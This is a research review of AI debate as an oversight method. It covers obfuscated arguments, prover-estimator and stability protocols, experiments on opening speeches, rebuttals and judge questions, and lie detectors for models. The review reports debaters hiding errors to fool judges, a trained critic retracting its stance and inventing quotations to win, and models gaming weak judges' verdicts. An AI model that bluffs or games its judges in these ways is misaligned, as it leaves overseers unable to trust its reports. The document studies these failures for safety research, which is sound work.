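Barnes found a less artificial case while arguing both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. The honest side reasoned that, without friction, both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side cited Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and concluded that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

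The judge has no good default in such cases, because trusting every argument in which the opponent can't name an error lets obfuscated arguments win, while distrusting every long argument that the opponent insists contains an error makes sound arguments lose. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. One had around 30 claims before the debaters had worked out even half of it, and the two sides' probabilities for a single step differed by at most a few percentage points. Judges would often have needed to be 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

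In the discussion of the update, a reader suggested something very close to having debaters commit in writing before questioning. Both debaters would write out their whole argument in language the judge understands, read each other's text, and then quote from it during the debate. If the honest debater called a passage unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to point to the sentences that supported it. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only if the argument is short enough to write in full.

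Debaters with realistic computing power could then solve only problems in the complexity class MA, those for which someone can write a proof of moderate length that a fast checker can verify using random numbers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a protocol with a similar restriction. An AI defending a piece of software under that protocol would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

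### Doubting every step a little

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to keep debates short without requiring the opponent to find the error. The opponent acts as an estimator and only has to assign a probability to each of the prover's subclaims.

Suppose an argument has ten steps, all of them needed, and both debaters know that exactly one step is false but not which. The estimator says that the conclusion is false and that each step is 90% likely to be true, which is consistent. The prover has to pick a step and bet against the estimator's number. If it bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the step is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Since the prover can't tell the steps apart, hiding the error from everyone, including itself, gives it an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

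In the full protocol, the chosen step becomes the new claim, the prover breaks it into smaller steps, and the estimator assigns probabilities to those. The prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts how the estimator's new probabilities will disagree with its old one. Human judgement settles the last step, using evidence from running the prover again with no memory of the debate, much like the copies in the 2019 rules. The rewards grow each round, so a prover that has lost a little in every round to a lying estimator can recover all its losses when the estimator finally contradicts itself or the judge.

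The main theorem is that, against any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average and needs computing power comparable to the prover's. "Comparable" allows for a large factor, because the bound grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, this factor alone is about a billion, so the result is meaningful only when *q* is small. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, which makes it more useful for training than for deciding one important case.

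### How delicate an argument can be

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a sound argument. Suppose all ten steps are true, and the estimator again says 90% for each and calls the conclusion false. The honest prover rightly bets that 90% is too low, but it gains only 0.1, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion. With 100 steps it would gain only 0.01.

The protocol therefore favors provers whose arguments hold up when their subclaims are slightly uncertain. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

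Compare a chain of ten steps with a claim that most of 99 published studies support a drug:

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all needed | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 of 66 | about 3.9 |

The honest prover can lose if the only known arguments for a true answer are delicate, because the protocol cannot distinguish a sound delicate argument from an obfuscated one. This makes the protocol less useful, but a dishonest prover still loses on average whether or not its argument is stable. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of delicate arguments, since one bad step can ruin them. The paper suggests handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check, and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

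*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes stability an explicit rule about what a debater may submit. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and commits to a yes or no for each. Her answers must together imply the claim she is defending, or she loses immediately. Bob can then object that the argument is too delicate, and he wins if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge what is left.

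If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most do not, at least 17 of those 66 answers are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, knowing nothing about medicine, and it will be false at least a quarter of the time. If the debate goes three levels deep, with similar majorities at each level, his chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 200 times would catch the lie more than 95% of the time, whereas checking the full argument would mean checking nearly a million claims. If Alice instead says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, Bob can object that a single bad study would overturn her conclusion.

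This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for every individual question and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does. The paper also proves that no protocol, however good its rules for questioning, can do substantially better on these problems if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Catching a lie takes on the order of ρ^*d* such verdicts, where *d* is the depth of the argument.

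For written openings, this suggests requiring each side to file a case that would still hold if some of its reasons failed. The honest debater who carelessly placed Reno west of San Francisco offered only one reason, so a single mistake was enough to make a correct answer lose. This requirement would protect an honest debater from its own mistakes and force a dishonest one to make many false claims instead of hiding one.

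### From proofs to trained models

These proofs do not establish whether language models would learn to behave like the debaters in them. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. Theirs needs both theoretical guarantees about the rules of debate and experiments showing that training produces the intended behavior. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents its protocol as a contribution to the theory and says that the sketch still has many gaps.

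In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on the protocol, in what they call its first full implementation. Both debaters were small Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and they argued about multiple-choice questions on long passages. A stronger language model replaced the human at the final step. The researchers trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and used reinforcement learning to train the prover.

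Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% with the smallest model, and the prover's behavior barely changed. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned probabilities near 50% to everything, even though it could read the passage.

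Guan and Hou conclude that this kind of training cannot teach models the behavior that the protocol's incentives favor, and that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their evidence for the second point is weak. Their prover could not break a claim into relevant parts, which the protocol requires and much more capable models can do. They also kept the debates shallow to save computing power, and they never tested the estimator against an obfuscated argument.

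## How much do opening arguments settle, and what do later rounds add?

If judges make up their minds from the opening arguments, rules about the later rounds can change few verdicts. Several research teams have tested this by removing those rounds, and in most cases the verdicts barely changed. But most of these debaters were hired writers or models that nobody had trained to debate. Later rounds look more useful when the judge is weak and a model trains on that judge's verdicts.

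### Results from 2022 to 2024

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested written openings alone. Hired writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, backed by one to three quotations. 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments did not help, and in a later survey a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

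The writers had worked independently, so no argument pointed out the flaws in another. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore paid writers to attack the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, gave one verdict before reading these replies and another afterwards. They were right 72.8% of the time before and 72.2% after. Without any arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time on both verdicts.

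When the researchers increased the reward for abstaining if unsure, the share of right answers judges gave after the replies rose from 60.6% to 64.7%. But it also rose, from 63.3% to 66.7%, when judges saw no arguments, so the replies explain little of the increase. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

These judges could consult the story for up to five minutes, so they depended on the debaters much less than the judges in Michael and colleagues' study, who saw only quotations. The replies also attacked arguments that other people had written, and nobody came back to defend them, so no debater had to stand by its opening.

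In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger test with language models, covering nine sets of questions on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on judge accuracy. It also didn't matter whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or sequentially. Kenton and colleagues call the result on rounds a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but add that trained debaters might make better use of the extra rounds.

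They also examined what they call open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given by itself and the other opposes it. For this they reused the existing debates in which a debater's assigned answer matched its own. In open consultancy, the judge accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers and rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Letting a model choose the answer it commits to therefore doesn't remove the need for an opponent, because a model can sincerely commit to a mistake.

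Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama 3 model to win two-round debates about stories that the judge couldn't read (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The judge was just as accurate after one round as after two. They also showed the judge two one-sided cases together, written by consultants who never saw each other's text. The judge was right 75% of the time with these paired cases, 77% with debate and 68% with a single consultant. So most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge reading both cases together, and little came from the replies.

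Training nevertheless changed the debaters' speeches, which contained 96% more quoted words by the end. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants with similar training came to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. Training against an opponent may therefore improve opening speeches even if the opponent's replies rarely change a verdict.

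### A critic that takes its stance first

Elasky and colleagues ran the most detailed recent comparison of openings with full debates. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. A debate went as follows:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and records whether it agrees or disagrees, before either side has argued.
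3. Both write a speech at the same time, then a second one after reading the first pair.
4. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct.

Neither side may change its position after step 2. The critic may agree with the proposer, so neither side has to defend something it believes to be false. In the openings-only version, the judge reads only the solution and the critic's opening. In consultancy, the judge reads the solution and the proposer's defense of it.

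Judges were scored by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. For correct solutions, F1 = 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts the correct solutions that the judge approves, *FP* the wrong ones it approves, and *FN* the correct ones it rejects. F1 for wrong solutions uses the same formula, with "correct" and "wrong" swapped and "approves" and "rejects" swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all 100 is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

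The table shows the gains in macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Full debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over the solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
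| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy on the first three pairings. The differences on the other two could be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points. On the first three, the judge gave the same verdict after the openings as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, and its scores at those two points were statistically indistinguishable.

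Some of the verdicts that did change got worse. For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues looked at debates in which the critic agreed with the proposer, and the judge accepted the solution after the openings but rejected it after the full debate. In these debates, the judge tended to invent its own counterexample, often with arithmetic mistakes, and use it to overrule both debaters.

The judge's instructions encouraged this by telling it to distrust the proposer's defense and work through a test of its own. With a simpler prompt, the gain from debate on this pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using the larger model as the judge reduced it to 3.3, and making both changes left 1.9 points, which is within the noise. Debate scored between 83 and 85 throughout. The gain shrank because consultancy improved from 69 to 82, so much of the original advantage came from the judge doing badly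 without debate.

### When the critic's opening helps

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the three successful pairings from the two unsuccessful ones. One is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, so the judge had little to learn from it. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage isn't enough by itself.

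The other condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem itself. On the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 91% of cases with a critic. On the gpt-oss pairing, they did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The judge had started to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

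Both conditions held on three pairings and neither held on two, so these results can't show whether either condition is enough on its own. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis that fits their data.

On the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. Once a judge scores about as well as the critic, later speeches can help only by adding information the critic did not have at the start. The proposer's defense might do that, for example by showing that a supposed bug is harmless. But the critic had already committed to its stance and could not concede. The ban on changing sides may be one reason the later rounds added nothing, and testing a version that allowed concessions would show whether it was.

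### When the verdict becomes the reward

In a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both solver and critic and was trained on the judge's verdicts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. It got about 67% of the validation set right when solving the mathematics problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

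To estimate a rough ceiling, they also trained the solver directly on the answer key, and its accuracy peaked at 77.3%. The two points the solver gained from having a critic closed about 45% of the gap to this ceiling.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TN* is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that approves 90% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones scores 0, because its approval carries no information. Without a critic, the judge's score fell steadily during training, and the solver's accuracy fell after its peak. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer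 key would not know to stop training at the peak.

A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, kept the critic from winning through length alone. The critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. But it may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Written openings would need a similar limit if debaters trained on the verdicts of a judge that was also swayed by length.

The critic's prompt instructed it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it only when the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training and rarely did so by the end. Prompting it to argue against the solution produced the same behavior. Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and it learned to ignore that instruction too, because correct answers won more often. A commitment rule that exists only in the debaters' prompts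 would probably lose its effect in the same way. For the rule to last, training would have to reduce a debater's reward whenever it broke the rule.

### Rebuttals and weak judges

With the standard judge, letting the solver rebut the critique did not help further. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. This weaker judge was most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. Solver accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the solver trained under the weakened judge became almost as accurate as the one trained under the standard judge without a rebuttal.

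The debates were unpleasant to read. The critic made up quotations from the solution when arguing before the weakened judge, and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's rebuttal used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics with the rebuttal than without it. The rebuttal apparently helped by making the critic's bluffs less effective.

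Arcadia Alignment, a research group, developed a cheaper stand-in for training in 2026. For each question, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments) wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then estimated how likely the solution was to be correct. The researchers imitated a trained solver by favoring the solutions that did best with the judge. Under their method, called best-of-*n*, the solution ranked *r*-th from the bottom out of *N* has this chance of selection:

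P(*r*) = (*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% if every solution were equally likely. The critic's choices work the same way, but favor the critiques that hurt the solution most.

The team tested 28 questions. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this, and a rebuttal improved accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on ARC puzzles. Giving the solver extra thinking of the same length as the debate did not help as much on either task.

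On proofs written for Lean, a program that checks mathematics, the rebuttal made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Extra thinking also worked better than debate on these proofs. A judge that cannot run Lean has to guess whether a line of code will work, and a confident rebuttal may make a bad proof look better.

One of the programming problems shows how much a critique can achieve without careful checking. The task was to find how many moves a random walk on a hub with several arms takes, on average, to visit every point. For two arms of length one, the solver's formula gives 6. One critique also arrived at 6 and found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. According to another, the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

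The right answer is 5. The first move always reaches one end, the second returns to the hub, and the walk then needs three more moves on average to reach the other end. The judge was right to reject the solution, but the counterexample that convinced it contained an arithmetic error. If the solver had been honest and the formula correct, the same kind of mistake could have led the judge to reject a good solution unless a rebuttal exposed it.

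### Why a reply can matter without changing verdicts

Comparing verdicts with and without the later speeches shows whether those speeches change the judge's mind when the openings stay the same. In training, the later speeches also change the openings, because the model learns which openings hold up against a reply.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, and 50 of them are bluffs, meaning wrong answers presented confidently. The judge accepts 90% of the bluffs if nobody replies and 10% if somebody does. It accepts the same 60% of the genuine attempts either way. Removing the replies would change only 40 of the 1,000 verdicts, so the verdicts with and without replies would agree 96% of the time, close to the rate Elasky and colleagues found.

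Suppose the model then trains on those verdicts. Without replies, a bluff earns 0.9 on average and a genuine attempt 0.6, so the model learns to bluff. With replies, a bluff earns 0.1, so the model stops bluffing. Once it has stopped, removing the replies would change no verdicts, even though the replies are why it stopped.

This fits the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which the solver started writing in the judge's voice only when it was trained without a critic. Similarly, a rule against changing one's story may seem useless when tested on existing models that seldom try it, but still prevent debaters from learning to do it in training.

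Inaccurate verdicts can also be useful for training, because a bad judge may still reward the right behavior. A judge that rejects 90% of correct solutions and 99% of wrong ones is ten times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment therefore measured whether the solver became more accurate and did not require the judge to improve.

The evidence is less clear on whether the critic must also learn. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, choosing stronger critiques and rebuttals did not measurably change the solver's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic, and conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

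Best-of-*n* can only choose among solutions that the solver already writes, separately for each question, while training can lead the solver to discover a trick that works on every question and use it widely. A fixed critic may therefore cope with best-of-*n* but not with training. But a test on 28 questions could have missed a small benefit from stronger critiques, and Kenton and colleagues give few details of their preliminary runs.

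### A critic that changes sides

Kenton and colleagues contrast their study with a concurrent one in which a model also trained as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. That solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to defeat correct solutions with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could solve most of these problems before training, and that the experimenters had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

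In one version of that experiment, the critic spoke twice, with the solver's rebuttal in between. Through reinforcement learning, the critic learned to say in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the last speech. The solver therefore had no objection to answer in its rebuttal and no turn left once the critic raised one. A commitment rule is meant to prevent this kind of retraction.

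Elasky and colleagues' rule, which fixes the critic's stance before anyone argues, would have prevented this. The critic could still have tried to win by opposing every solution from the start with baseless objections, but the solver could then have answered them. A rule that fixes only the stance would still let the critic save a new objection for its last speech, so the critic might also have to state its reasons in its opening.

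None of these experiments compares binding openings with non-binding ones, but this setup would be a good one for doing so. One group of critics could train without restrictions, while critics in a second group would lose the debate if they reversed their opening stance. In a third group, critics could change sides, but the solver would speak last. If the second and third groups did equally well, the chance to reply would be a sufficient safeguard, and debaters could remain free to correct honest mistakes.

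## Does questioning help the judge once the openings are in?

An opponent attacks whatever seems easiest to attack, which may not be what the judge is unsure about. A judge who can question the debaters can ask about those doubts directly. Two research teams let human judges ask questions in debates about short stories. One of the teams also ran debates without questions and found that the judges were equally accurate either way.

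### What a question can do, and how it can go wrong

A debater writing an opening has to guess what the judge will find unclear. The judge can use a question to identify a point that is still open, ask what a word means, or raise a consequence the debater left out. In the Reno example, the dishonest debater would never have brought up San Francisco's longitude unless asked.

But a judge who knows less than the debaters may ask about a side issue and miss the decisive one. Each answer also gives a dishonest debater another chance to persuade the judge, and the question reveals what the judge currently believes.

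### Questioning people who had read the story

In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions with 19 people who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve of them were from New York University's debate team. Each session was about a question with two possible answers, based on a science-fiction story of around 28,000 characters. The judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

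Both debaters wrote openings of up to 750 characters at the same time. The judge then commented or asked questions, and gave each answer a probability that the debaters could see. The debaters replied one after the other, and the judge chose whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* was the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* was the number of times the judge had continued. For a judge who was 90% confident, another round was worth the 0.05 penalty if it raised that confidence by about two percentage points.

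| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would have scored −1. The average judge did better than that only in human debates. In human consultancies, judges could ask as many questions as they liked and still did worse, partly because dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant.

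GPT-4's lies were easier to catch. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie reveals that the consultant is lying, whereas a judge who finds no lie may still have doubts. Questioning may therefore help a judge detect a bad liar more than it helps the judge confirm that a speaker is honest.

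One of the stories is about a Russian spy, Pashkov, who sells weapons to two Cubans. The judge has to decide whether he wants them as scapegoats (the right answer) or wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the openings in the human debate, the judge was 70% confident in the wrong answer, having overlooked that the honest debater's quotation mentioned weapons. The honest debater pointed this out, and the judge asked how buying weapons could get the Cubans framed. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice from them and leaves it in a stolen car. The judge ended up 99% confident in the right answer.

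Another judge discussed the same question with a human consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant mentioned that Pashkov had pocketed an invoice, but the judge never asked why. When the judge asked what could be said for the other answer, the consultant brought up the Cubans' arrest but not the invoice in the car. After asking for the first and last lines of the story, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. Both judges asked reasonable questions, but only the first heard from someone who knew the answer and wanted to give it.

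### The same debates with and without questions

All of Michael and colleagues' main conditions included questions, so the table shows the effect of having an opponent. In early pilots, they also tried debates without judge participation. Debaters repeated the same arguments, judges stayed confused about basic matters, and debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated their case. But the debaters also decided when to stop in these pilots, so the lack of questions was not the only difference. Michael and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the pilots.

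Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made this comparison directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions from the same collection of stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts and another copy of it chose the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech and 900 in total. In the static version, the judge read the finished debate and decided. In the interactive version, the judge could also write to the debaters in the two breaks between rounds.

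Twenty-one human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, about half of them after debates and half after consultancies. They were right in 88% of debates, whether or not they could ask questions, and in 78% of consultancies. Judges who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues were surprised that asking questions didn't help, since it lets judges steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

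The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With about 240 verdicts in each version of debate, the margin of error on the difference would be around 6 points in either direction if the verdicts were independent. It is somewhat larger because they share judges and questions.

Khan and colleagues also tested model judges on 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of them, was correct about 76% of the time after static debates. Adding questions made every model judge less accurate. But GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the added questions, so the weaker judges were reading answers to questions they hadn't written.

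After this, several teams left judge questions out of their debates. Kenton and colleagues, who based their 2024 setup largely on Khan and colleagues', let judges ask questions only in consultancies, and Carro and colleagues did the same in 2026. Exceptions include *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which gives the judge a turn in each of three rounds. But the evidence that questions add nothing to debate still comes mainly from debaters that are nearly three years old and far weaker than current models.

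### What this says about written openings

In both studies, the debaters wrote openings before the judge asked questions, so Khan and colleagues measured what the questions added. To find out how much the openings helped, they would have needed debates in which the judge questioned debaters who had not written anything.

Their debaters also had to stick only to their assigned answers. Michael and colleagues even told GPT-4 explicitly that it could revise its arguments and claims during the debate, but not its answer. In the notation used earlier for openings, binding and questions, Khan and colleagues estimated

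*A*(1,0,1) − *A*(1,0,0),

while the case for commitment depends on *A*(1,1,1) − *A*(1,1,0), the effect of questions on debaters who must stand by what they wrote. In the invented example that went with this notation, the first difference was two points and the second ten. An experiment of this size would probably have missed the two.

The same goes for Elasky and colleagues' finding that verdicts rarely changed after the openings. Nobody asked questions in the later rounds, so we cannot tell from them whether a good question would have changed more verdicts.

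### Weak questions or weak answers?

Questions might not have helped because the judges asked poor ones. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer and recorded the reasons, often more than one per case. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

Debates led to wrong verdicts for different reasons. In 67% of those verdicts, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the matter. In 26%, it had not properly answered its opponent. It had left a judge's question or concern unaddressed in only 5%. A better question could have helped in some of these cases, but a judge who has not read the story does not know which passage to ask for. So, at least in debates, poor arguing by the honest debater explains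 more of the errors than poor questioning does.

GPT-4 was often bad at answering questions too. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge asked both GPT-4 debaters to respond to each other, describe Pashkov's plans and summarise the story. Each time, both repeated the same line, in which he says he favors "any disturbance close to the United States". Across Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates.

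With practice, Michael and colleagues' judges found questions that worked better. Asking a consultant for evidence against its own answer let it reply that the story contained none. A request for evidence that disproved the other answer was harder to dodge. Judges also asked consultants to extend a quotation at a particular line and explain the longer passage, which could force a dishonest consultant to contradict itself. Asking GPT-4 to summarize the whole story sometimes helped, because the model would give away the correct answer while arguing for the wrong one. More capable debaters would probably not make that mistake.

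Questions may matter more when there is no opponent to raise objections. When Khan and colleagues extended their sessions to as many as six rounds, model judges became more accurate in consultancies but not in debates. The researchers suspect that continued questioning made judges less likely to go along with the consultant, although longer sessions also gave them more evidence.

Carro and colleagues found no such benefit with much newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, was right 84% of the time before a consultancy and 77% afterwards. Questioning may not have caused this drop, because the judge's accuracy also fell from 85% to 79% after debates without questions, though that second drop could be due to chance.

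### How good are the questions that models write?

In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models write questions that could expose a contradiction. An older model, Flan-UL2, answered 20 questions about short scenes and explained its answers. In one scene, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while another hands out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model explained that the first guest was giving items, but then chose the second. A good follow-up question would be whether donating items counts as giving, because "yes" would contradict its choice of the second guest and "no" would contradict its explanation.

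The best method worked in three steps:

1. A model breaks the scene and the explanation into simple claims, such as "the first guest was donating items".
2. The program looks for claims that connect to one of the possible answers.
3. The model turns them into a yes-or-no question and records which reply would be consistent with the explanation.

Human raters gave full marks to 45.0% of this method's attempts, meaning that the question could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected reply. Another 30% of attempts produced no usable question. When the researchers simply asked Llama 3 to write follow-ups, 38.3% got full marks, and another 45% were clear yes-or-no questions that could not have exposed a contradiction.

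The questions tended to be better when the explanation had more sentences, because it then contained more statements to question. The number of words made little difference. If this holds in debate, questioning would help judges more when the debaters' openings make several distinct claims than when they give only an answer. Asking for more questions at once made the questions worse. The share with full marks fell from 37.5% with one question to 21.7% with three, averaged over the versions tested.

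These results come from 20 starting questions and older models. Current models would probably write better questions. Villa and colleagues also rated only the questions themselves, so their results do not show how many errors the questions would catch.

### Catching a model in a contradiction

For several years, researchers have looked for contradictions between models' answers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, LMvLM, in which one model cross-examines another over several turns. LMvLM does not require an earlier copy of either model, unlike the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues proposed.

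*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) describes a test with two questions about the same fact. The first is about a long chain of connections with one broken link, and the second is about a shorter chain that depends on the same link. If the model notices the break only in the short chain, its answers conflict. The paper treats this as a sign of deception, but the model could also have made an honest mistake on the harder question. A judge who finds such a conflict in a debate has good reason to ask again, but not enough evidence to conclude that the debater lied.

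A debater can also lie consistently. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a large set of conversations for testing lie detectors, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and either answer can be honest or deceptive. Some of the thirteen kinds of follow-up ask directly whether the first answer was true, while others make the model commit to specifics or to an implication of what it said. The two answers may conflict if only one is deceptive, but a model that lies in both may be repeating the same false story.

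Some detectors therefore use the model's internal activity instead of comparing its answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes one that prompts the model to say whether it lied in its last message, and reads that activity as the model answers yes or no. Its median balanced accuracy across the models tested was 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 0.5, and a detector that caught 65% of lies and cleared 99% of honest answers would score 0.82. Asking instead whether the answer was honest or truthful lowered the score to 0.79.

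This is the best numerical result among these methods, but the follow-up question works differently from a judge's question in a debate. The detector relies on signals that a judge reading the transcript cannot see, so the model does not have to contradict itself or even answer truthfully. The detector also works only if lying leaves a trace. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that interrogation works on people partly because lying tends to make them stressed. It gives the counterexample of a model that is just a huge table of stored answers. Some of those answers might count as deceptive, but the model would look them up in the same way as honest ones.

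Mistakes that a model makes consistently are hard to catch for a similar reason. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that existing detection methods do poorly on errors that a model repeats whenever it gets the same question. But different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding signals from a second model made the errors much easier to detect. In many debate experiments, including Khan and colleagues', both debaters are copies of one model and may miss the same errors. A different model could therefore ask useful questions that neither debater would raise.

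## How do the order and style of written arguments sway the judge?

A judge has to read one opening before the other, and one may be longer or sound more expert. These differences can sway the judge even though they have nothing to do with who is right. Debaters who file their openings simultaneously may not address each other's arguments. Filing in sequence lets the second debater respond to the first, but it gives one side an extra chance to attack.

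### Five reports and time for two

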